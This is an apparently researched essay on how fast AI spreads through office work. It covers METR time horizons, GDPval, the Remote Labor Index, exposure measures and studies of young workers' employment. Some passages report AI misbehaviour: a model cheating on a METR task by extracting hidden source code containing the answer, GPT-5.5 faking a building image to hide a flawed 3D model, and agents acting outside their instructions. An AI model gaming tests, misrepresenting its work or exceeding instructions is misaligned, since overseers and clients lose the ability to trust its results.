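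When an automated system makes a mistake, the company that uses it may have to pay. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the refund because its policy did not allow this. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay damages. The sum involved in one fare is small, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers before anyone notices.

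Professional rules further slow AI's spread, especially in medicine. The 2025 guide gives malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices as reasons doctors won't simply hand over their decisions to AI. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribed dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Narayanan accepts that there are often good reasons for regulation that keeps AI out, but thinks governments will have to change some of it before people can get the full benefit.

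### Is AI already spreading fast?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because the effect of a new feature on work depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. They are answering the objection that people have taken up AI faster than almost any earlier technology. A popular chart, for example, shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix.

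They also think the chart compares products that aren't alike. A social network is little use until a person's friends join, Spotify initially required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. Meta's Threads grew at least as quickly as ChatGPT at first but then proved somewhat disappointing. ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users.

These criticisms of the chart are fair, but they don't show that diffusion is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor say that two months is too short for the hard parts to have begun. They also concede that AI has removed one old source of delay. In the 1990s, a family might wait years for computers to become affordable, and by the time it bought one, someone in the household had often used the internet at work. A new AI feature can reach everyone at once, and people have to decide immediately whether to use it. Narayanan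 and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only "slightly faster", although it feels much faster. They give no measurement to support this.

### Could AI clear its own path?

Capable agents could do some of the work of overcoming these barriers, which we have so far assumed people must do at human speed. How much agents could help depends on the barrier.

**Old systems** look like the easiest barrier for AI to overcome, since agents have already converted some software quickly. An agent could also collect some **tacit knowledge** by reading years of emails and interviewing staff, if they were willing to share what they knew. **Liability and regulation** may be harder to overcome, because an agent could draft an application to a regulator in minutes, but the regulator would still have to decide.

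AI agents must become reliable before they can do much to speed their own adoption. A sensible insurer, for example, won't let agents rebuild its payment system until it trusts them. If agents did become reliable, installing AI could suddenly go much faster. This is conjecture, but the possibility means that a slow start would not prove that adoption must take decades.

Narayanan replies in the keynote that AI companies can't solve these problems in the lab. He expects people to overcome them gradually as they use AI, over a couple of decades, even if models stop improving. But an agent connecting systems inside an insurance company works outside the lab, so his reply doesn't fully answer the objection. In a footnote to the guide, he and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

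Competition could also speed up adoption. An established insurer has to reorganise thousands of employees and replace old software, but a new company could build its procedures around agents from the start. If it could charge much less, its rivals would have to change quickly or lose customers.

The guide does not address this directly. It discusses competition mainly as a reason why gains from AI can disappear, particularly in law and science. For example, if AI lets both sides in a lawsuit produce more documents, each side has more to read and neither gains an advantage. In the keynote, Narayanan adds that many companies that rushed to automate have run into unexpected costs and legal liabilities. A company can therefore fall behind its competitors by automating too early as well as too late. Regulation also limits how far newcomers can undercut established companies, because both need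 the same licences.

Software companies have much less of this protection, so competition should force change there first. If new companies with very few employees took much of the software market within a few years, that would be strong evidence against a transition lasting decades.

### How much does "normal" concede?

The legal review site Jotwell calls "AI as Normal Technology" a clever label but predicts that it will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. Their central thesis, which they describe as a very weak claim, is that AI affects society through a long chain of causes and that people can intervene at many points along it.

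Narayanan goes well beyond that weak claim. He expects people to have fundamentally reorganised work within a couple of decades, and he wonders whether software companies will still be necessary. His "normal" transition would then be roughly twice as fast as the electrification of factories.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. Even if that is right, it doesn't make the essay wrong. A more serious problem is that the weak claim is compatible with very rapid change, because AI could pass through all four stages in ten years or in forty. The forecast of slow change depends mostly on how long adaptation will take, the stage with the least evidence.

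## How much office work can AI do, and how much is it used for?

There are figures for what AI models can do and for how many people and firms use them, but nobody has measured the next stage, how fast organisations adapt. The results on capability vary widely with the test. In 2026 the best models could complete about half of a set of software tasks that take a skilled person a week, but the best score on a test of ordinary freelance projects was 16 percent. Use has grown, although fewer than a quarter of American businesses reported using AI in mid-2026.

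### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

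METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that carries its current readings, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts the job as a two-hour task. An agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

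*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the task length at which *P* is one half (the 50 percent horizon), and *b* sets how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer.

METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success but only 25 minutes for 80 percent, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Those two points put *b* at about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have a 26 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a 99 percent chance only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. The half-minute figure is calculated from the curve. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

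A model with a two-hour horizon may also consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

### Why METR distrusts readings above 16 hours

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, METR needs both shorter tasks that the model completes and longer ones that it fails. It has been running out of tasks that the best models fail. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26.

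The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. With the January collection, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. Those shifts made progress since 2024 look faster, with the horizon doubling every 89 days on the new tasks compared with every 109 days on the old ones.

By February, METR's estimates were very uncertain. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on its chart that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

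In June METR could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of a different problem, cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on how many such cases METR caught and how it scored them.

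*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of tests that METR published in November, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

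| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | no figure | Faisal |

The first three rows date from before METR corrected its calculations in March 2026, and the last row comes from the new tests, so the table shows the overall trend more reliably than the differences between neighbouring rows.

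The new tests also include work that requires judgement, and models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but a computer can't check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

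### How much of a working day does the horizon describe?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50 percent standard does not address reliable performance at all. The 80 percent figures are lower. Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours at 80 percent, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam, compared with 16 hours or more at 50 percent. GPT-5's 50 percent figure was about five and a half times its 80 percent figure.

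METR answers that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates. If both keep doubling every 3.6 months, the fourfold to fivefold gap between them means the 80 percent horizon trails by seven to nine months. That is short compared with the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect adaptation to take. But many office jobs need far better than 80 percent reliability, and the study of agent reliability by Rabanser and colleagues gives little reason to think the last few percentage points will be as easy to gain.

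Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that the people it timed were a very small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks have complete instructions, can be scored automatically, and don't require negotiating with a colleague. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

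METR also says that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires have never seen the project before. A new employee or freelancer could do its two-hour task in two hours, but someone who knew the project might need much less. If familiar staff were ten times as fast, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to four hours of their work. At the current rate of doubling, this would postpone any given milestone by about a year, but it would not by itself slow the trend.

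AI is also unusually well suited to software work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other activities, including operating a computer through its screen and driving a car, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a one-week horizon in software might have a horizon of only minutes in some other job.

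Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, which provide a useful check on the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The estimated rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

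On this evidence, agents succeed about half the time on real workplace tasks that take people two to four hours, compared with tasks of about a week in METR's tests. Much of that difference could arise because METR timed newcomers, who take longer than staff familiar with the work. Agents still improved quickly. By October they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long.

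Naam is gloomier in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimating that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times too long, respectively, and says the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. Those estimates extrapolate from a general index of AI capability. Compared with the 4 hours for Mythos Preview, the gaps would be about 27-fold and 15-fold, although that model is older than the agents OpenAI was using by October. If unfamiliar staff account for at most a tenfold difference, they can't alone explain even these smaller gaps. Agents at work seem to fail on many short tasks that METR's tidy test set doesn't include.

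### Two tests of paid office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's test of how well AI models do ordinary professional work. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to America's gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. A model receives a request and any reference files, then produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Other experts in the occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer.

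In 2025 the experts rated just under half of the best model's files at least as good as the professional's. Performance had been rising at a roughly steady rate, so later models should do better. OpenAI calculated that a professional who tried the model first and corrected its output could finish sooner and more cheaply than one working alone.

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI tested agents on larger pieces of work, giving them whole projects that freelancers had already done for pay (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The team collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and kept 240, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one project, the agent has to turn a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements into a floor plan, several furniture layouts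 and realistic pictures of a bathroom. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of results that pass.

The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent in October 2025. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 attempted only 218 projects because the American government restricted access to it before testing was finished. Counting every project it didn't attempt as a failure would lower its score to 14.6 percent.

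Part of the improvement came from better working arrangements. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent them back for correction until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Freelancers had been paid $200 or less for half the projects, so if Fable 5 spent its full limit on one of these, it would have used at least three-quarters of the freelancer's fee.

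The same model can do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index partly because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks require the kinds of file that language models produce best. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve video, audio or three-dimensional design, so the agent must operate specialised software and notice when something looks or sounds wrong. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its three-dimensional model remained flawed.

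A project can also fail because of one bad part. Suppose it has ten parts that must all be right, and mistakes in one part don't affect the others. An agent that gets each part right 70 percent of the time will complete about 3 percent of such projects. At 83 percent per part, it will complete about 16 percent. Real projects aren't this regular, but the example shows how a moderate improvement on single tasks can multiply the success rate on whole projects, and why an agent that gets most parts right can still fail most projects.

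A project's length matters less than these other features. 新智元 reports that on the Remote Labor Index, unlike in software, projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't be applied to design work.

GDPval's mix of work is closer to that of an insurance company or a law firm than the Remote Labor Index's is, but someone has already defined each task and gathered the files. The Remote Labor Index leaves more of the job to the agent, but it includes far more visual design than most offices do and excludes projects that require talking to the client. Neither test covers more than a small part of what Narayanan and Kapoor call deciding and delivering.

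### How many firms and workers use AI?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. It changed the wording of the question in November 2025, so answers from before and after that date are not directly comparable. On the new question, the share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate of half a percentage point a month, half of American businesses would use AI in about 2031.

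Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents in August, up from 27 percent a year earlier. A company can count as scaling up agents even if most of its employees never use one. The Census Bureau's figure has the same weakness, because a business counts as using AI whether one employee uses it or all of them do.

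Surveys of workers give higher numbers, because people often start using a chatbot before their employer has a policy on it. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), found that 23 percent of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, about two years after ChatGPT's release. By comparison, about 25 percent of workers used a computer in 1984, three years after IBM launched its first personal computer. The economists concluded that AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. Including use at home, it had spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet.

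That comparison probably flatters AI slightly, because office workers in 2024 already had the equipment they needed to open ChatGPT.

How much each person uses AI may matter more than how many people use it. At OpenAI, where staff have early access and good reason to experiment, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices the company charges outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Use differs almost tenfold even among researchers at one AI company, so a national percentage of "users" must combine people who rewrite an occasional email with people who direct agents all day.

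Businesses hold back partly because they don't fully trust AI. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued after METR's May reading that a new record won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

### Theoretical and observed exposure

In March 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of what AI could do in each occupation with what its customers use it for. It used an American government database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. Its measure of what AI could do, called theoretical exposure, came from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They scored a task 1 if a language model alone could let people do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would require extra software, and 0 otherwise.

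Observed exposure counts only tasks that appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task gets full weight if customers automate it and half weight if they work on it with the model. Anthropic then averages the tasks according to each one's share of the working week.

An imaginary claims clerk spends 40 percent of the week writing letters, 30 percent checking forms, 20 percent phoning garages and 10 percent in meetings. A model could speed up the letters and forms by itself, but it would need extra software for the phone calls, so they count half. The clerk's theoretical exposure is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 80 percent. If customers automate the letters, check forms together with Claude, and use it for nothing else, the forms count half and observed exposure is 0.4 + 0.15, or 55 percent.

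Computer and mathematical occupations had a theoretical exposure of 94 percent and an observed exposure of 33 percent. Office and administrative occupations had a theoretical exposure of 90 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any single occupation, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers had an observed exposure of 67 percent. About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks and mechanics, were in occupations with no observed exposure.

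The theoretical score measures whether AI can make a task twice as fast, so even 100 percent would not mean that AI could replace the worker. The observed score gives collaboration half weight, which creates part of the gap between 94 and 33. If programmers used Claude for every task but always worked alongside it, their observed exposure would be 50 percent. The 61-point gap is therefore weaker evidence of unused potential to disrupt jobs than The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* suggests.

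Other parts of the gap are real. For example, Anthropic has not seen anyone use Claude to authorise prescription refills, a task it says a language model could clearly speed up. Legal limits, unsuitable software and the need for someone to verify the result could all explain why. But the theoretical ratings reflect the language models of early 2023, so they may leave out tasks that agents can now do.

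Anthropic's data cover only its own customers. Programmers especially like Claude, which raises the figure for software, while a lawyer who uses ChatGPT or a firm's internal system isn't counted. Anthropic also generally can't tell whether a customer used the answer, corrected it or threw it away. OpenAI's figures on its own researchers have a similar limitation, and both companies have a commercial interest in showing that their products do useful work.

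Within these limits, the records show that businesses delegate more than individuals do. In its September 2025 Economic Index report, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of conversations in the Claude app. The share of app conversations in which people simply handed over a task had risen from 27 to 39 percent in less than a year. Businesses' use is more automated partly because they use the programming interface to connect Claude to software that runs without anyone typing. Customer service is one of the jobs becoming more automated.

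### Is it still a tool?

Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft, reads it and changes two sentences is using a tool in the ordinary sense. The agents in the Remote Labor Index, which had up to 24 hours for each project, are harder to describe as tools. A client could send such an agent a brief in the evening and open the finished files the next day without choosing any of the steps in between, whereas Narayanan's crane operator watches the load the whole way.

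A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, so a longer one doesn't translate directly into more hours of unsupervised work. METR says that when agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. An agent might spend part of a day on software that would take a programmer a week. The person who commissioned it would then have to review a week's worth of decisions made by the agent or accept them unread.

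The law can still treat such a system as a tool, as the tribunal did when it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. This settles who pays for a mistake, but it doesn't help a manager predict what the system will do next. In 2026 agents sometimes acted outside their instructions, both in tests and on real organisations' computer systems. Delegating to an agent raises some of the same problems as delegating to a contractor, because both fill in whatever the instructions leave open, but a contractor, unlike an agent, can be dismissed or sued.

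Employers could have a second agent check the first one's work, as the Remote Labor Index team did. That helped the agents improve their files, but people still had to inspect the work. When the team used AI to judge the finished projects, it gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times what it should have been. A client who relied on that judgement would have accepted roughly two inadequate projects for every good one.

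## What has AI done so far to output and white-collar jobs?

Programmers use AI more than almost any other profession, so its effect on output should be easiest to find in software. AI has greatly increased the amount of code they write, but the number of finished products has grown much less. Researchers have found no general loss of white-collar work. American companies have been hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the decline.

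### More code, but not as much more software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

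That increase includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the team compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimate that AI raised a developer's output by only about 12 percent at first, but that the gain grew as people used the tools more, reaching 46 percent by April 2026.

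Developers chose when to start, so even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of about 14 and 18 percent. Neither gain is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The team thinks these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The additional pull requests were also more often new features and bug fixes than routine maintenance. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company had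 to undo changes no more often than before, although that would not reveal problems that take years to surface.

He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending. The gain was 44 percent in code begun since 2022 but 12 percent in older code, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An insurer with decades-old systems might therefore gain much less.

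A pull request is also only a step toward a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

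| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

So coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180 percent, but releases rose only 30 percent. The researchers attribute this to the parts of the process that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, is:

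1/*Y*³ = ½ × 1/*X*³ + ½ × 1/*H*³

Here *Y* is finished output, *X* is the code going into the stage and *H* is human effort, and all three start at 1. If AI raises *X* to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. But if AI also doubled what people accomplished in the later work, raising *H* to 2, output would reach about 2.3. This is much the same point as Narayanan and Kapoor's "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", with an estimate from real projects added. The estimate doesn't show that the bottleneck is permanent, and the AI reviews at He's company are an attempt to remove part of it.

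Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software markets, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. These apps may be poor products, or customers may need longer to discover them. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

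### Does higher output per worker mean fewer jobs?

If each developer released 30 percent more software and customers wanted no more than before, companies would need 23 percent fewer developers. But customers could buy more software if it became cheaper. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026), the labour economist Guy Berger points out that developers' share of American employment rose over the previous year, even though AI had changed their work more than it had changed most jobs.

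The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to take over radiologists' work, but Thompson's figures for spring 2026 showed their employment and pay still rising. Faster reading may encourage hospitals to order more scans, and a doctor still has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. An ageing population would also need more scans even without AI, so the rise alone doesn't show whether AI has increased or reduced the demand for radiologists.

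Translators have less protection, because a customer can often use a machine translation without a professional's signature. Many are freelancers, so they could lose commissions or accept lower rates without any employer cutting a job. Payroll records would not show these losses.

Economists have begun to see that AI could either reduce or increase demand for their own work. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks that roughly ten people with AI could do much of the analysis that the council did with a staff of about 35. But Casey Mulligan, a former council economist, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had helped increase the demand for economists, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

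### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by theoretical exposure, which is how much of a job language models could speed up, and divides them into five groups. It then compares how the number of workers of each age has changed in each group since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

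The study's widely quoted figure of 19 percent is the **gap** between young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers in less exposed ones. The **fall in employment** in the exposed jobs was 11 percent. Suppose that in November 2022 there were 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups and another 100 in the three least exposed. By June 2026 there would be 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others, so the exposed jobs would have 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs.

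The gap continued to widen, reaching 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Among workers of all ages, employment rose by 6 percent across all occupations and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Young people's rate of leaving exposed jobs, through resignation or dismissal, fell at least as much as in other jobs. Basic pay hardly diverged between exposed and other jobs, although the records exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

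The researchers also used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude (automation) from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in jobs with more automation, but not in jobs where people used Claude mainly as an assistant. The link between automation and falling employment weakened steadily with age. One possible reason is that beginners rely more on textbooks and written procedures, which a language model has also learned, while experienced workers have knowledge that nobody wrote down. This explanation is tentative, because the difference between occupations in their reliance on written knowledge is no longer significant once the researchers account for education.

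### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and remote work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing a pattern and have not shown that AI caused it. Several other things changed at about the same time.

**Interest rates** began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Economists at Google blamed them for the weak hiring of young people, according to Fortune (2026). When borrowing is expensive, companies tend to hire less, which affects new graduates more than people who already have jobs. But the occupations that usually suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When the Stanford team accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stayed at 18 percentage points. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the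 team's measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and may not capture how the latest ones affected office work.

**Hiring during the pandemic** could explain some of the later decline, since office jobs did unusually well in 2020 and may simply have returned to normal. In a longer series beginning in 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. It was roughly back to its old level by November 2022, and then fell about another 17 points. Excluding technology companies or computer occupations makes little difference. The end of the pandemic boom can't easily explain the fall after 2022, because it took employment well below its old level.

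**Remote work** is the most serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, argues that managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance and may therefore prefer experienced staff. It estimates that remote work accounts for 64 percent of the rise.

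*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Jobs that suit AI can usually also be done from home. The correlation between the two is 0.77, about as strong as the correlation between the heights of parents and their children, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. A study that looks only at AI could therefore mistake the effect of remote work for the effect of AI. When Lambert and Schindler included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Before ChatGPT was available, the junior share of new hires had already fallen about five percentage points from its 2019 level.

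The Stanford team, using ADP data, got a different result. Accounting for remote work only narrowed their gap from 18 points to 15. They found the same pattern among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler instead used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and defined juniors by role rather than age.

Remote work explains the early decline in junior hiring better than AI does, because it came first. It explains less well why the gap grew by another four points in the year to mid-2026, unless its effects take years to build up. The two causes may also work together. Once a company has put its documents, meetings and instructions online so that people can work from home, an AI system can use them too.

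### How well does the result hold up?

Accounting for education weakens the Stanford result more than accounting for any of these other explanations. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 percentage points. In the set of firms that begins in 2021, the gap falls from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic harmed students' education, or the market for graduates worsened for some unrelated reason, the smaller figures are better estimates. But if AI replaces young graduates because it has learned much of what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Researchers can't tell which is true from statistics alone.

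The ADP firms may also differ from the rest of the economy. They are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was about 13 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, with a margin of error that included zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the difference between the two estimates is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it comes from changes to how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

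Other government records, which cover actual jobs rather than survey answers, show a pattern by age and exposure broadly similar to ADP's. Fewer young people are getting jobs exposed to AI at many large American firms. It is less certain how far this extends beyond those firms, and even less certain how much of it AI caused.

### Why do other studies find little?

In October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either, as EconoTimes reported.

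Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached a similar conclusion in July, although the company's chief executive has warned of mass losses of entry-level office jobs. McCrory found that unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among workers in less exposed jobs. American unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory did see weaker hiring of young people in exposed roles, but did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

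Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had changed earnings and recorded hours in Denmark very little, which also suggests a small effect, at least in the first years. Their result is about people who already had jobs, and the Stanford study also found little change among most such workers.

These findings can all be true because the group with the large gap is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 21-point difference in growth for that 57 percent amounts to 12 percent of the jobs young people held in 2022, but less than 1.2 percent of all jobs. An economist looking at total employment could easily miss a difference that small among the effects of interest rates, trade and immigration.

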